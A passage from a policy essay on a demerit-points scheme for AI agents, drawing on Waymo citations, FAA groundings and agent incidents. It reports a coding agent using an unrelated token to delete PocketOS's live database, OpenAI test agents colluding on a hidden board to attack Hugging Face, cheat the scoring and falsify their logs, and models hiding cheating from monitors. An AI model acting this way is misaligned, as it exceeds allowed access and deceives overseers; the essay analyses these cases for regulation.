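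The argument is right that an agent can't learn from a punishment it has no record of, but a threat only has to be in the agent's context when it decides. Grok 4.1 Fast changed its behaviour after reading a sentence about someone else's fine, and most of the Spanish drivers who took more care under the points scheme had never lost a point. In the market experiment, notices gave agents their record again each round, and a deployer could do the same with points. Johnson accepts that attentive operators and agents that keep a memory can still be deterred, and the proposal lets both look up an agent's current status.

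Such notices work only if somebody puts them in the prompt, and even then some models ignore them or accept a small penalty and break the rule anyway. With an access control, such as a payment system that rejects every order above €1,000, the furniture maker's agent can't place a larger order, whatever its instructions contain. A scheme authority should therefore rely on access controls and treat any effect of the notice on the agent's behaviour as a bonus. The deployer can test for this effect by running the same tasks with and without the notice. It would have to repeat the test for every new model version, because Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

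Johnson's simulation provides no evidence for or against sanctions. Its 100 agents were simple scripted types, such as "honest", "lazy" and "malicious", rather than language models, and the sanctions never triggered in any of the 30 runs of each scenario. Removing the sanctions from the protocol changed none of the results, including the reported 3 to 7% of agents wrongly sanctioned.

Training could make the effect of a sanction last. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the log of warnings, fines and recoveries to train later models, but they haven't tried it. Such training might also teach a model to avoid detection instead of avoiding the offence. Ozer and Nti cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. Only whoever controls the training, usually the developer, can train a model this way, and they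 need a reason to spend the money.

### When it pays a company to repair a fault

A company that cares only about cost will repair a fault when

*C* < *N* × *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of the repair, *N* is the number of incidents it would prevent, *p* is the chance that the authority detects and records each one, and *F* is what each recorded incident costs the company.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent cancels an average of 20 orders a year after the supplier has started work, and the suppliers bear the loss. The authority detects half of these incidents and fines the company €100 for each one it detects. A repair would save the company 20 × 0.5 × €100 = €1,000 a year in fines. If the repair costs €3,000 and the company looks only one year ahead, it will keep paying the fines.

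Now suppose that the tenth recorded incident in a year also brings a one-month suspension, which would cost the company €10,000 in staff time and late deliveries. If incidents occur at random, the company has about a 54% chance of reaching ten. The expected cost of the suspension is about €5,400 a year, which raises the value of the repair from €1,000 to about €6,400, so the company should now pay for it. The threat also grows as the count rises. With nine incidents on record, the next one costs €10,100, much as each new offence mattered more to drivers in Quebec who were close to a ban.

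This incentive depends heavily on detection. If the authority detects a quarter of the incidents rather than half, the expected number on record falls from ten to five, and the chance of reaching ten falls from 54% to about 3%. The repair is then worth only about €800 a year. Halving the detection rate thus removes almost nine-tenths of the incentive, whereas with fines alone it would remove half. When suspension is close, hiding incidents therefore also becomes more valuable, and it may cost the company less than repairing the fault.

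*N* can be much larger for a developer, because one change to the model may prevent incidents at thousands of customers. But the developer will only take those incidents into account if it is itself penalized for them or loses customers over them.

### Waymo's parking tickets

Waymo, a robotaxi company backed by Alphabet, received seven times as many parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 as in 2024, while the average fine hardly changed. In 2024 it received 589 tickets at an average of about $110. It received 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines for those 8,309 tickets came to $957,008, or roughly $115 each.

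At the 2026 rate, Waymo pays about $60 a month in parking fines for each of its roughly 1,200 Bay Area cars. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Electrek that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo" (*Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines*, 2026). Waymo replied that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", is working with the city's fleet programme and is continuously trying to improve.

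Many of the tickets came from the same few places. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 of them, or about $66,000 in fines. The repair rule is easy to apply here because these incidents were already detected. If it would cost Waymo $100,000 to stop its cars from parking illegally there, the fines over those eighteen months would not justify the expense. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports that 64 of the company's 83 Austin parking citations were for the same type of violation. The 83 fines totalled $9,325, about $112 each, and Waymo had paid most of them.

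However, changing where the cars stop may harm Waymo's service more than it seems. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, points out that the cars are mostly stopping to let passengers in or out, and that San Francisco has very little free kerb where they can legally stop. Waymo would lose customers if it sent passengers several streets away. If Herger is right, a heavier penalty might reduce the service more than it improved the driving, and the city could do more good by creating legal places to stop.

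### Large fines and reputation

A company might reply that a sufficiently large fine would work as well as a suspension. The repair rule supports this, since *F* is the same whether the company loses the money in fines or in lost business. In the market experiment, warnings and fines produced nearly all of the effect. Drivers in Quebec also committed fewer offences once their insurance premiums depended on their points. Fines that rise with every repeat offence could therefore give a company much the same incentive as the threat of suspension.

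Fines are difficult to set. A city can hardly charge $100,000 for blocking a bus stop once, and a fine that Waymo would notice could bankrupt a small deployer. The cost of a suspension rises to some extent with the size of the business, because a larger business loses more revenue for each day it is closed. But suspending a larger business also inconveniences more customers, which may make an authority reluctant to do it. If companies don't expect the authority to carry out the threat, it adds nothing to *F*.

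Reputation can deter companies without a points scheme, but only if somebody publishes the incidents and customers or regulators care. Gazetteer SF had to obtain the San Francisco figures from the city. By the time it reported them, California's regulators had already allowed Waymo to expand its service, which Electrek puts at 18 counties. An injured passenger would presumably have attracted much more attention than a blocked bus lane. The case for points is therefore strongest for faults that occur thousands of times but are individually too minor to make the news.

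An authority can tell that companies are accepting its penalties without fixing the problem when the same few faults keep recurring and incidents don't fall relative to how much the agents are used. In San Francisco, Waymo's parking tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026, while its Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. These figures don't show whether the cars' parking got better or worse, because they don't include the number of pick-ups and drop-offs in the city.

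## Choosing what carries the points: instance, deployment, model version or company

When a Waymo car gets a parking ticket in San Francisco, the city issues it to that particular car, but Waymo's software chose where to stop and the company pays the fine. An authority running a points scheme for AI agents must similarly choose whether to give points to the instance, the deployment, the model version or the companies behind them. The points should go to whichever has the fault. Otherwise, a suspension may be too narrow to take the fault out of use, or so wide that it stops agents that were working properly.

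### What each suspension would stop

Suppose one of the furniture maker's forty purchasing instances orders the €9,000 of laptops. Suspending that instance hurts almost nobody, but the company's software can immediately start a replacement with the same instructions and spending permission. Points on an instance make sense only if the fault lies in that run, for example because hidden text on a supplier's web page misled the agent, or if the instance runs for months and keeps its own notes.

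Suspending the deployment stops all forty instances. This deals with faults in the furniture maker's own set-up, such as a payment tool without a limit, but leaves the same model running at other companies. If the fault is in the model, the furniture maker loses its agent because of something it did not cause and cannot fix. Separate records for each deployment can also hide a shared fault. If a model version makes the same mistake once a year at each of 1,000 deployers, it causes 1,000 incidents a year, but each deployer records only one.

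Suspending a model version stops it everywhere, so it is the only one of the four options that deals directly with flawed weights. It also shuts down the agents of thousands of deployers who have never had an incident. These deployers lose less if they can switch back to an earlier version, though they would have to test their agents again.

A company-wide suspension stops every agent that a deployer runs, or every model that a developer offers. It is justified when replacing the software would not fix the fault, for instance because the developer releases models without adequate tests or the deployer ignores complaints from suppliers. It also does the most damage to people who had nothing to do with the incidents. If the furniture maker were suspended for what its purchasing agent did, its customer service agent would stop too.

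| Fault | Example | Who should carry the points | What happens if the points go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions | The payment tool accepts orders of any size | Deployment | Suspending the model version stops firms that set a proper limit |
| Bad instructions | The prompt tells the agent to take every bulk discount and omits the budget | Deployment | Suspending the instance lets the next copy start with the same prompt |
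| Flawed weights | The model misreads prices written in the European style, whoever deploys it | Model version | Suspending one deployment leaves the fault at all the others |
| Poor company practice | The developer repeatedly releases models without testing how they handle payments | Developer | Suspending one version leaves the next one just as likely to fail |

Real incidents often involve more than one row of this table. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. This also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud provider's platform did not require anyone to confirm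 it.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke, but had also left a powerful token accessible to it. Points for the token should go to the deployment. Whether the model version should also get points depends on how often it breaks written rules at other companies, which cannot be determined from the PocketOS record alone.

### How aviation divides responsibility

The FAA avoids some of this difficulty by issuing separate certificates. A pilot certificate covers one person, and an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. A type certificate covers a design, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, and an air carrier certificate lets an airline operate. The FAA can therefore ground one corroded aircraft, or stop an airline with poor maintenance from flying, without grounding every aircraft of the same design.

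An aircraft design corresponds roughly to a model version, and an airline to a deployer. The pilot has no close counterpart, because the same model does the pilot's work in every copy. Every agent running on the same version may therefore share an error of judgement that aviation would attribute to one pilot.

The FAA has sometimes grounded a whole design. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA suspended the design's type certificate on 6 June, which grounded all 138 DC-10s registered in the United States, and restored it on 13 July. Investigators traced the engine's loss to American's maintenance. To save time, its mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and the pylon that holds it to the wing as a single unit, which cracked the pylon's mounting. Continental Airlines had used a similar shortcut.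 The suspension also grounded the DC-10s of airlines that had followed the manufacturer's procedure.

Even so, the grounding was defensible. The FAA did not yet know how far the damage extended. The investigators also criticised the design, because the mounting was easy to damage and losing an engine could disable systems the pilots needed to keep control.

The FAA at first acted too narrowly on the 737 MAX. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, the same system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the design three days later and lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software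 to compare two sensors and the FAA had set new training requirements for pilots. The grounding kept airlines from flying even the aircraft that had never crashed for twenty months, because they all had the same flaw.

Regulators grounded the DC-10 after one crash and the 737 MAX after two, without relying on a points total, because another failure could have killed hundreds of people. An authority can take longer to decide whether the instance, deployment, model version or company should carry the points when the typical incident is a €200 overspend.

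### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, are a test case for whether many vehicles with the same software should count as one driver. From the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, which is illegal in Texas. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

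The cause was a fault in one software release, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

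Points on individual cars would have missed this fault. Suppose that Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and that the 24 violations the district had counted by mid-January were spread among them at random. One or two cars would have had two violations, and there would have been only about a 5% chance that any car had the three needed for suspension under a three-strikes rule. If the rule had treated the fleet as one driver, the fleet would have reached three strikes in about two weeks.

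Violations continued after the fix, which is harder to explain if one software version is one driver. Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. That delay can't explain the five further violations the district had recorded by mid-January. They came in eight weeks that included several weeks of holidays, or roughly one per school week, so the rate had not clearly fallen. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed.

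At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. Points for the worker's mistake would go to Waymo as a company, because it decides how to train remote staff and how much a car should rely on their answers.

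NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating the Waymo school bus incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete, but it has kept the total number confidential. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, though it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

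On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened eleven times since 1 October. The other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled them to. Both recalls covered two generations of Waymo's driving system. Keeping a separate record for each generation could have split the eleven freeway incidents across two records, while a company record would have kept them together.

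### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving while children travel to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. It also pointed to its wider record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

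If these figures are right, a citywide suspension could cause more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But a low overall crash rate doesn't excuse a specific fault that Waymo can repair, and the district had asked only for a pause of about eight hours a day. It is unclear whether the cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in the district, or nearly 200 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week was less than 1% of that, but nobody has published how often its cars met a stopped bus.

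The same problem would arise with a widely used model version that makes fewer mistakes than the people or older software it replaced. Before suspending it, an authority should ask what its deployers would use instead. Restricting only the task the model does badly would often be better, just as the Austin district wanted Waymo off the roads only at certain times.

### Who answers for a car without a driver

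California considered fining the companies. As introduced in 2024 by Assemblymember Phil Ting, Assembly Bill 1777 would have required police to cite the manufacturer when a driverless car broke a traffic law. A week before the end of the legislative session, Ting replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police send to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The amended bill became law that September.

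Ting told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that tickets would just become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. Human drivers worry about points, Ting said, but for Waymo "there's no 'You get three points and you're out of business.'" The notices were meant to give the DMV data on what was going wrong so it could make the roads safer.

The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, had opposed the original bill as "not operationally viable". Courts enforce traffic fines by suspending licences and taking money from wages or tax refunds, methods that do not clearly apply to a manufacturer. The council also argued that a court case would alert the manufacturer to a fault more slowly than the DMV could, leaving a dangerous car on the road for longer.

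The Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, objected that companies would get more lenient treatment than people. Peter Finn, one of its vice presidents, said ordinary Californians would also like "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". The union's members compete with driverless cars, but the complaint has some merit, because a notice with no consequence gives a company little reason to act.

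The council's objections concern the courts and would not stop California's DMV from keeping a points record itself, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Ting is right that a three-point limit would be meaningless for a company with thousands of cars, which could reach it within days however well they drove, but the limit could be adjusted for how much the cars drive. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a company's permit, so a notice may eventually have consequences.

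Regulating a fleet company is in some ways easier than regulating drivers. Smith and Wansley argue in *Regulating Robotaxis* that fleet owners are better able than individuals to comply with complex rules, and that imposing burdens on a few companies meets less political resistance, or at least a different kind, than imposing them on tens of millions of car owners. They also warn that a few companies may come to control much of the transport system. Suspending one of them could then leave a city without enough transport, and suspending a model that thousands of companies depend on would create a similar problem.

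### Why the agent cannot be the responsible party

A company still needs to be responsible for a record kept in an agent's name. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea of agents as independent actors at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as arguing that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability for harm they caused.

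This is one official's view of how to apply existing law, and no new rule or court decision supports it. It also fits some incidents better than others. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written instructions but stayed within the access it had, which people had created. Criminal law may leave a gap here. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, that US hacking laws are not well suited to extending liability to agents, because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

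An authority can still keep a record for each deployment or model version. Car registration works this way, with a number plate that identifies the car and a register that identifies its owner. The company would have to answer for the record, pay any fines and carry out the repair.

### Identifiers and registers

An authority can't assign points unless it can tell which agent acted, and current systems often don't show this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that the access tokens online services issue usually identify only a user or a device, and that an attacker can copy an AI system's name. Two instances working for the same user may therefore look identical to a supplier.

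"IDs for AI Systems" proposes giving each instance an ID, made up of a unique identifier and information such as the deployer's name, safety certificates and earlier incidents. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its incident and maintenance history. The incident record could cover one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions. If an instance starts others, their IDs could link back to it, so an investigator could trace a faulty order to the agent that delegated the task.

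A supplier would also need to know that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one in somebody else's name, and attaching a real ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections protect against the first and digital signatures against the second. Preventing the third requires tying the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now and would let agents without IDs use online services, perhaps with limits on how often they can act. A compulsory points scheme would need stricter rules for risky tasks such as payments, because a deployer could otherwise avoid points by leaving out the ID.

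The model version is easier to identify but does not single out an agent. One way to identify it is by a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classifies this hash as a "partial identifier" because every agent from the same release shares it. An authority could use the hash to find every agent that might have a faulty version, but it would need another identifier to find the agent that placed a particular order.

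Linking an agent to a company requires a further step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, as a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties. The paper also proposes certificates for individual instances that the issuer can revoke, so that services could recognise a suspended agent. But IDs are only useful if the other parties check them, and a supplier that ignores them would still deal with a suspended agent.

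These ideas suggest that a points scheme could use a register with one entry per deployment, listing the deployer, the developer, the current model version, the agent's permissions and a contact who can stop the agent. The deployer would update the entry whenever the version or permissions changed, and would keep a log identifying the instances. Waymo could identify all 3,067 cars in its recall because it owned them all. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can find its customers in much the same way. When a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, it can't trace who uses them, so the authority would rely on deployers to register.

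### Recording each incident at several levels

With such a register, the authority could record every verified incident against the instance, the deployment, the model version and the companies, but give points only where it finds the fault. Suppose 1,000 similar deployments use one model version and cause 60 incidents in a month. If the incidents are spread over 58 deployments, with no more than two at any of them, the cause is probably something they share. It may be the model version, or bad settings that the deployers all copied, so the authority should check whether other versions do better at the same work. If 45 of the 60 incidents come from one deployment, the authority should look there first.

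The authority should not automatically add points at all four levels. If 10,000 deployers each made one mistake with permissions in a year, the model version would collect 10,000 points even if its weights were sound, and its developer would be penalised for having many customers.

Under this rule, individual cars in Austin would have received no points. The August software release would have received points for the violations that Waymo's engineers traced to it, which could have justified a restriction around school buses until the fix was ready. When violations continued under the new software, the authority would have had reason to examine the company's testing and its remote staff. The rule works less well for PocketOS, because a single incident doesn't show a pattern. The authority could give the deployment points for the exposed token and record the incident against the model version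 without points, in case the same model ignores written rules elsewhere.

The rule also depends on investigations, which take time and often need information that only the developer or deployer has. Either company may blame the other. Until the authority knows the cause, it could restrict the deployment where the incident happened, to prevent a repeat there while affecting the fewest other people. If the next incident could kill someone, the authority would have to act more widely immediately, as the FAA did with the DC-10.

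If the authority has assigned points to the wrong holder, the same kind of incident will continue elsewhere during the suspension or return soon after it ends. When several deployments of one model reach their limits one after another, that suggests a fault in the version, and a fault that persists across several versions suggests a problem at the developer. The register is failing if the authority often cannot tell which deployment or version was involved in an incident.

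## Deciding what counts as an incident and checking reports

Before an authority can enter an incident in its register, it has to decide that one took place. The furniture maker's €9,000 laptop order clearly qualifies. The case would be less clear if the payment system had blocked the order, or if the agent had stayed within its limit but used a supplier that the company had warned it about in an old email.

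The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident qualifies if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. DLA Piper also says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission has drafted guidance with practical examples to clarify them.

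*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, whether or not anyone was harmed.

Neither definition would work alone for a points scheme. None of the furniture maker's overspends would count as a serious incident under the EU definition, so points would never build up. Under METR's definition, an agent whose prompt told it to take every bulk discount would have a clean record however much it overspent, because it was doing what the user asked.

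A definition that covers harm, broken rules and exceeded permissions would catch both kinds of case, but officials must be able to check each part. They can compare what the agent did with the permissions listed in the register. They should count a broken rule only if somebody had written it down and given it to the agent beforehand. Harm is harder to check because almost any mistake wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The list of offences therefore needs to set a minimum loss.

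### From report to recorded point

Suppose a timber supplier reports that the purchasing agent ordered forty oak table tops, then cancelled after the supplier had cut the wood. The authority would take the report through six steps:

1. Receive the report. The authority notes who sent it and which agent it concerns, and informs the furniture maker.
2. Preserve the logs. It orders the furniture maker and the developer to keep their records, since the instance that cancelled the order may have shut down within minutes.
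3. Establish what happened. It compares the agent's log with the supplier's copies of the order and the cancellation.
4. Assign the cause. The agent may have misread the delivery date, the prompt may have told it to cancel whenever it found a cheaper offer, or the supplier's own website may have shown that work had not started.
5. Grade the severity. It considers what the supplier lost and how far the agent went beyond its permissions.
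6. Record the result. It enters the incident, the cause and any points in the register, with reasons that the furniture maker can contest.

If the supplier's website was wrong, the furniture maker should get no points, even though its agent caused the loss. The fourth step therefore needs good evidence the most. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as misleading text on a web page) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell them apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Some of this material is sensitive, including users' prompts, so developers and deployers could keep part of it and hand it over only on request.

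Language models are still poor at finding the cause of an incident, although an authority with thousands of small reports will want to automate this work. Researchers test them on logs of failed tasks by teams of agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model that simply read the logs of hand-built teams identified the right agent 53% of the time and the right step only 19% of the time. More elaborate methods do better, but they also identify the right step much less often than the right agent. The authority needs the right step to assign points, because it has to know whether the agent made the error or a tool gave it false information.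 A person should therefore check the cause before the authority records any points.

### Testing criteria on ten real incidents

Rules for picking out incidents can fail even when the evidence is good. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. The criteria ask:

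- whether AI was a cause
- whether the law excludes the field, as it may for military uses
- whether the event belongs to a short list that always needs escalation
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- how severe the harm is, on a scale of one to five
- whether it has spread across borders
- whether damage in one country is permanent and affects others
- whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness

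Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". A state-sponsored spying campaign that used an AI coding agent went straight to escalation. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The discards included an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to act, and the developer may never learn of the harm. A rule like this would also miss the purchasing agent's blocked laptop order. The authority should record that order because the agent tried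 to exceed its permissions. It should not add points, since that would penalise the furniture maker for having a limit that worked.

Rules also miss harm when they assess each incident on its own. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised images of non-consenting people an hour. One image might rate two or three for severity, while millions together rate four or five. EU rules already require banks to combine incidents that share a root cause. A points scheme adds up small incidents, but only if they are recorded, so an authority that accepted only reports of serious incidents would still miss their combined harm.

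The third pattern is an unworkable threshold. The AI Act does not specify how developers should measure "serious harm to a person's health". SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds are measurable but exclude almost all smaller harms. The banking rules use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. An authority could grade overspends similarly, by the amount over the limit and the loss to outsiders.

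Finally, some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation marks the start of an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of such harms and acting when it rises abnormally. Points work poorly for these harms because there are no distinct incidents to count.

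The four patterns are convincing as criticisms of the legal texts, but the test gives less support to the eight criteria. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria and also did the grading, and they accept that other assessors might have judged differently. They are also inconsistent about the severity scale. Escalation for severity requires level four, and they report that the image case and the psychological harm case passed once they combined the events. Elsewhere they write that neither case reached level four in any category of harm. Officials will need worked examples before they can apply such a scale to thousands of cases, since its designers seem to have had trouble applying it to ten.

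### Who caused the PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 is a good test of assigning cause because both PocketOS, which lost its database, and Railway, which hosted it, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He says it was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had asked for a deletion.

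| Part of the cause | What went wrong | What could have prevented or limited the loss | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It chose to delete data to get past a login problem | Asking the user first | Anthropic |
| Coding tool | Its safeguards let the deletion through | Human approval for destructive commands | Cursor |
| Exposed credential | A token for managing web domains could also delete databases | A narrower token, kept out of the agent's reach | PocketOS and Railway |
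| Backup design | The deletion was immediate and took the backups with it | A delay, and backups stored elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS |

The usual test of cause is whether the loss would have happened without the fault. That test doesn't help divide responsibility here, because a change in any of the four rows could have saved all or most of the data. The authority has to ask what each party knew and controlled.

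Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account and customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Most of Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, whereas Crane wanted one that restricted what it could do. If PocketOS needed the token for the web domains of its live service, even a token limited to that service might have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS's deployment should still get demerit points for the exposed token, but fewer than if Railway had clearly warned the company.

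When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and it may not describe what produced the decision. The log of the agent's actions is better evidence, but only of this one case.

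Cursor's role is also uncertain. Its documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor agents deleted files against instructions. If those agents ran on different models, the common fault would lie in the tool. An authority could find this out only if its register listed the company that built the agent as well as the model's developer and the deployer.

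Railway ran no agent, so a scheme for agents could not give it points, but it could still learn from the findings. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported losing a database on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the company's programming interface were immediate and permanent, while those through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. An authority that had received the first report might have prompted this change before PocketOS lost its data.

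The apparent severity of the deletion fell within days, from a permanent loss of three months of business records on Saturday to a serious disruption by the time Abdelwahab wrote. When Crane wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers, mostly car rental firms, had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also gives the latest recoverable copy as three months old. Railway then recovered all the data from backups it kept at another site.

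If an authority graded incidents only by final loss, points would depend on luck. Drivers get points for speeding whether or not they hit anyone, and agents' points should likewise reflect the harm their actions were likely to cause. An authority could also use METR's catalogue, which grades overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task) separately from deception (what it did to avoid discovery). The PocketOS agent overreached badly, but neither account suggests it tried to hide what it had done.

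### One incident or 700

OpenAI's agents tried to hide things. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

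Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The number of incidents depends on what the authority counts. The connected attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 700 if the authority counts agents, or as two if it counts model versions. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. At six points per agent, the attack would earn 4,200 points, which would make any threshold meaningless.

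One reason to count agents separately is that joining was not automatic. OpenAI quotes agents that recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. But the 700 agents did not decide independently. Nearly all had the same weights and read the same messages, and over 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if the same specific fix would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a fix. Closing the shared channel would have stopped the agents from organising the attack, so their participation counts as one failure.

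Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. Preventing that would have required logs that agents could not alter, so it counts as a second failure within the same incident. This test works only if the fix is fairly narrow. If the fix were a monitor that caught every kind of misbehaviour, all incidents would count as one.

Time also matters. An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company erased the board when it rebuilt the affected system. It then restarted the tests, and agents had created a new board by 8 July.

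A sensible rule would start a new incident once the company has had a fair chance to fix the problem. Waymo's many parking tickets at one San Francisco address would count separately because the company had months to change where its cars stopped. OpenAI's activity before and after the July rebuild would count as two incidents. Although the leaders who handled the outage did not know how the agents had been communicating, a company's points should not depend on whether its teams share information.

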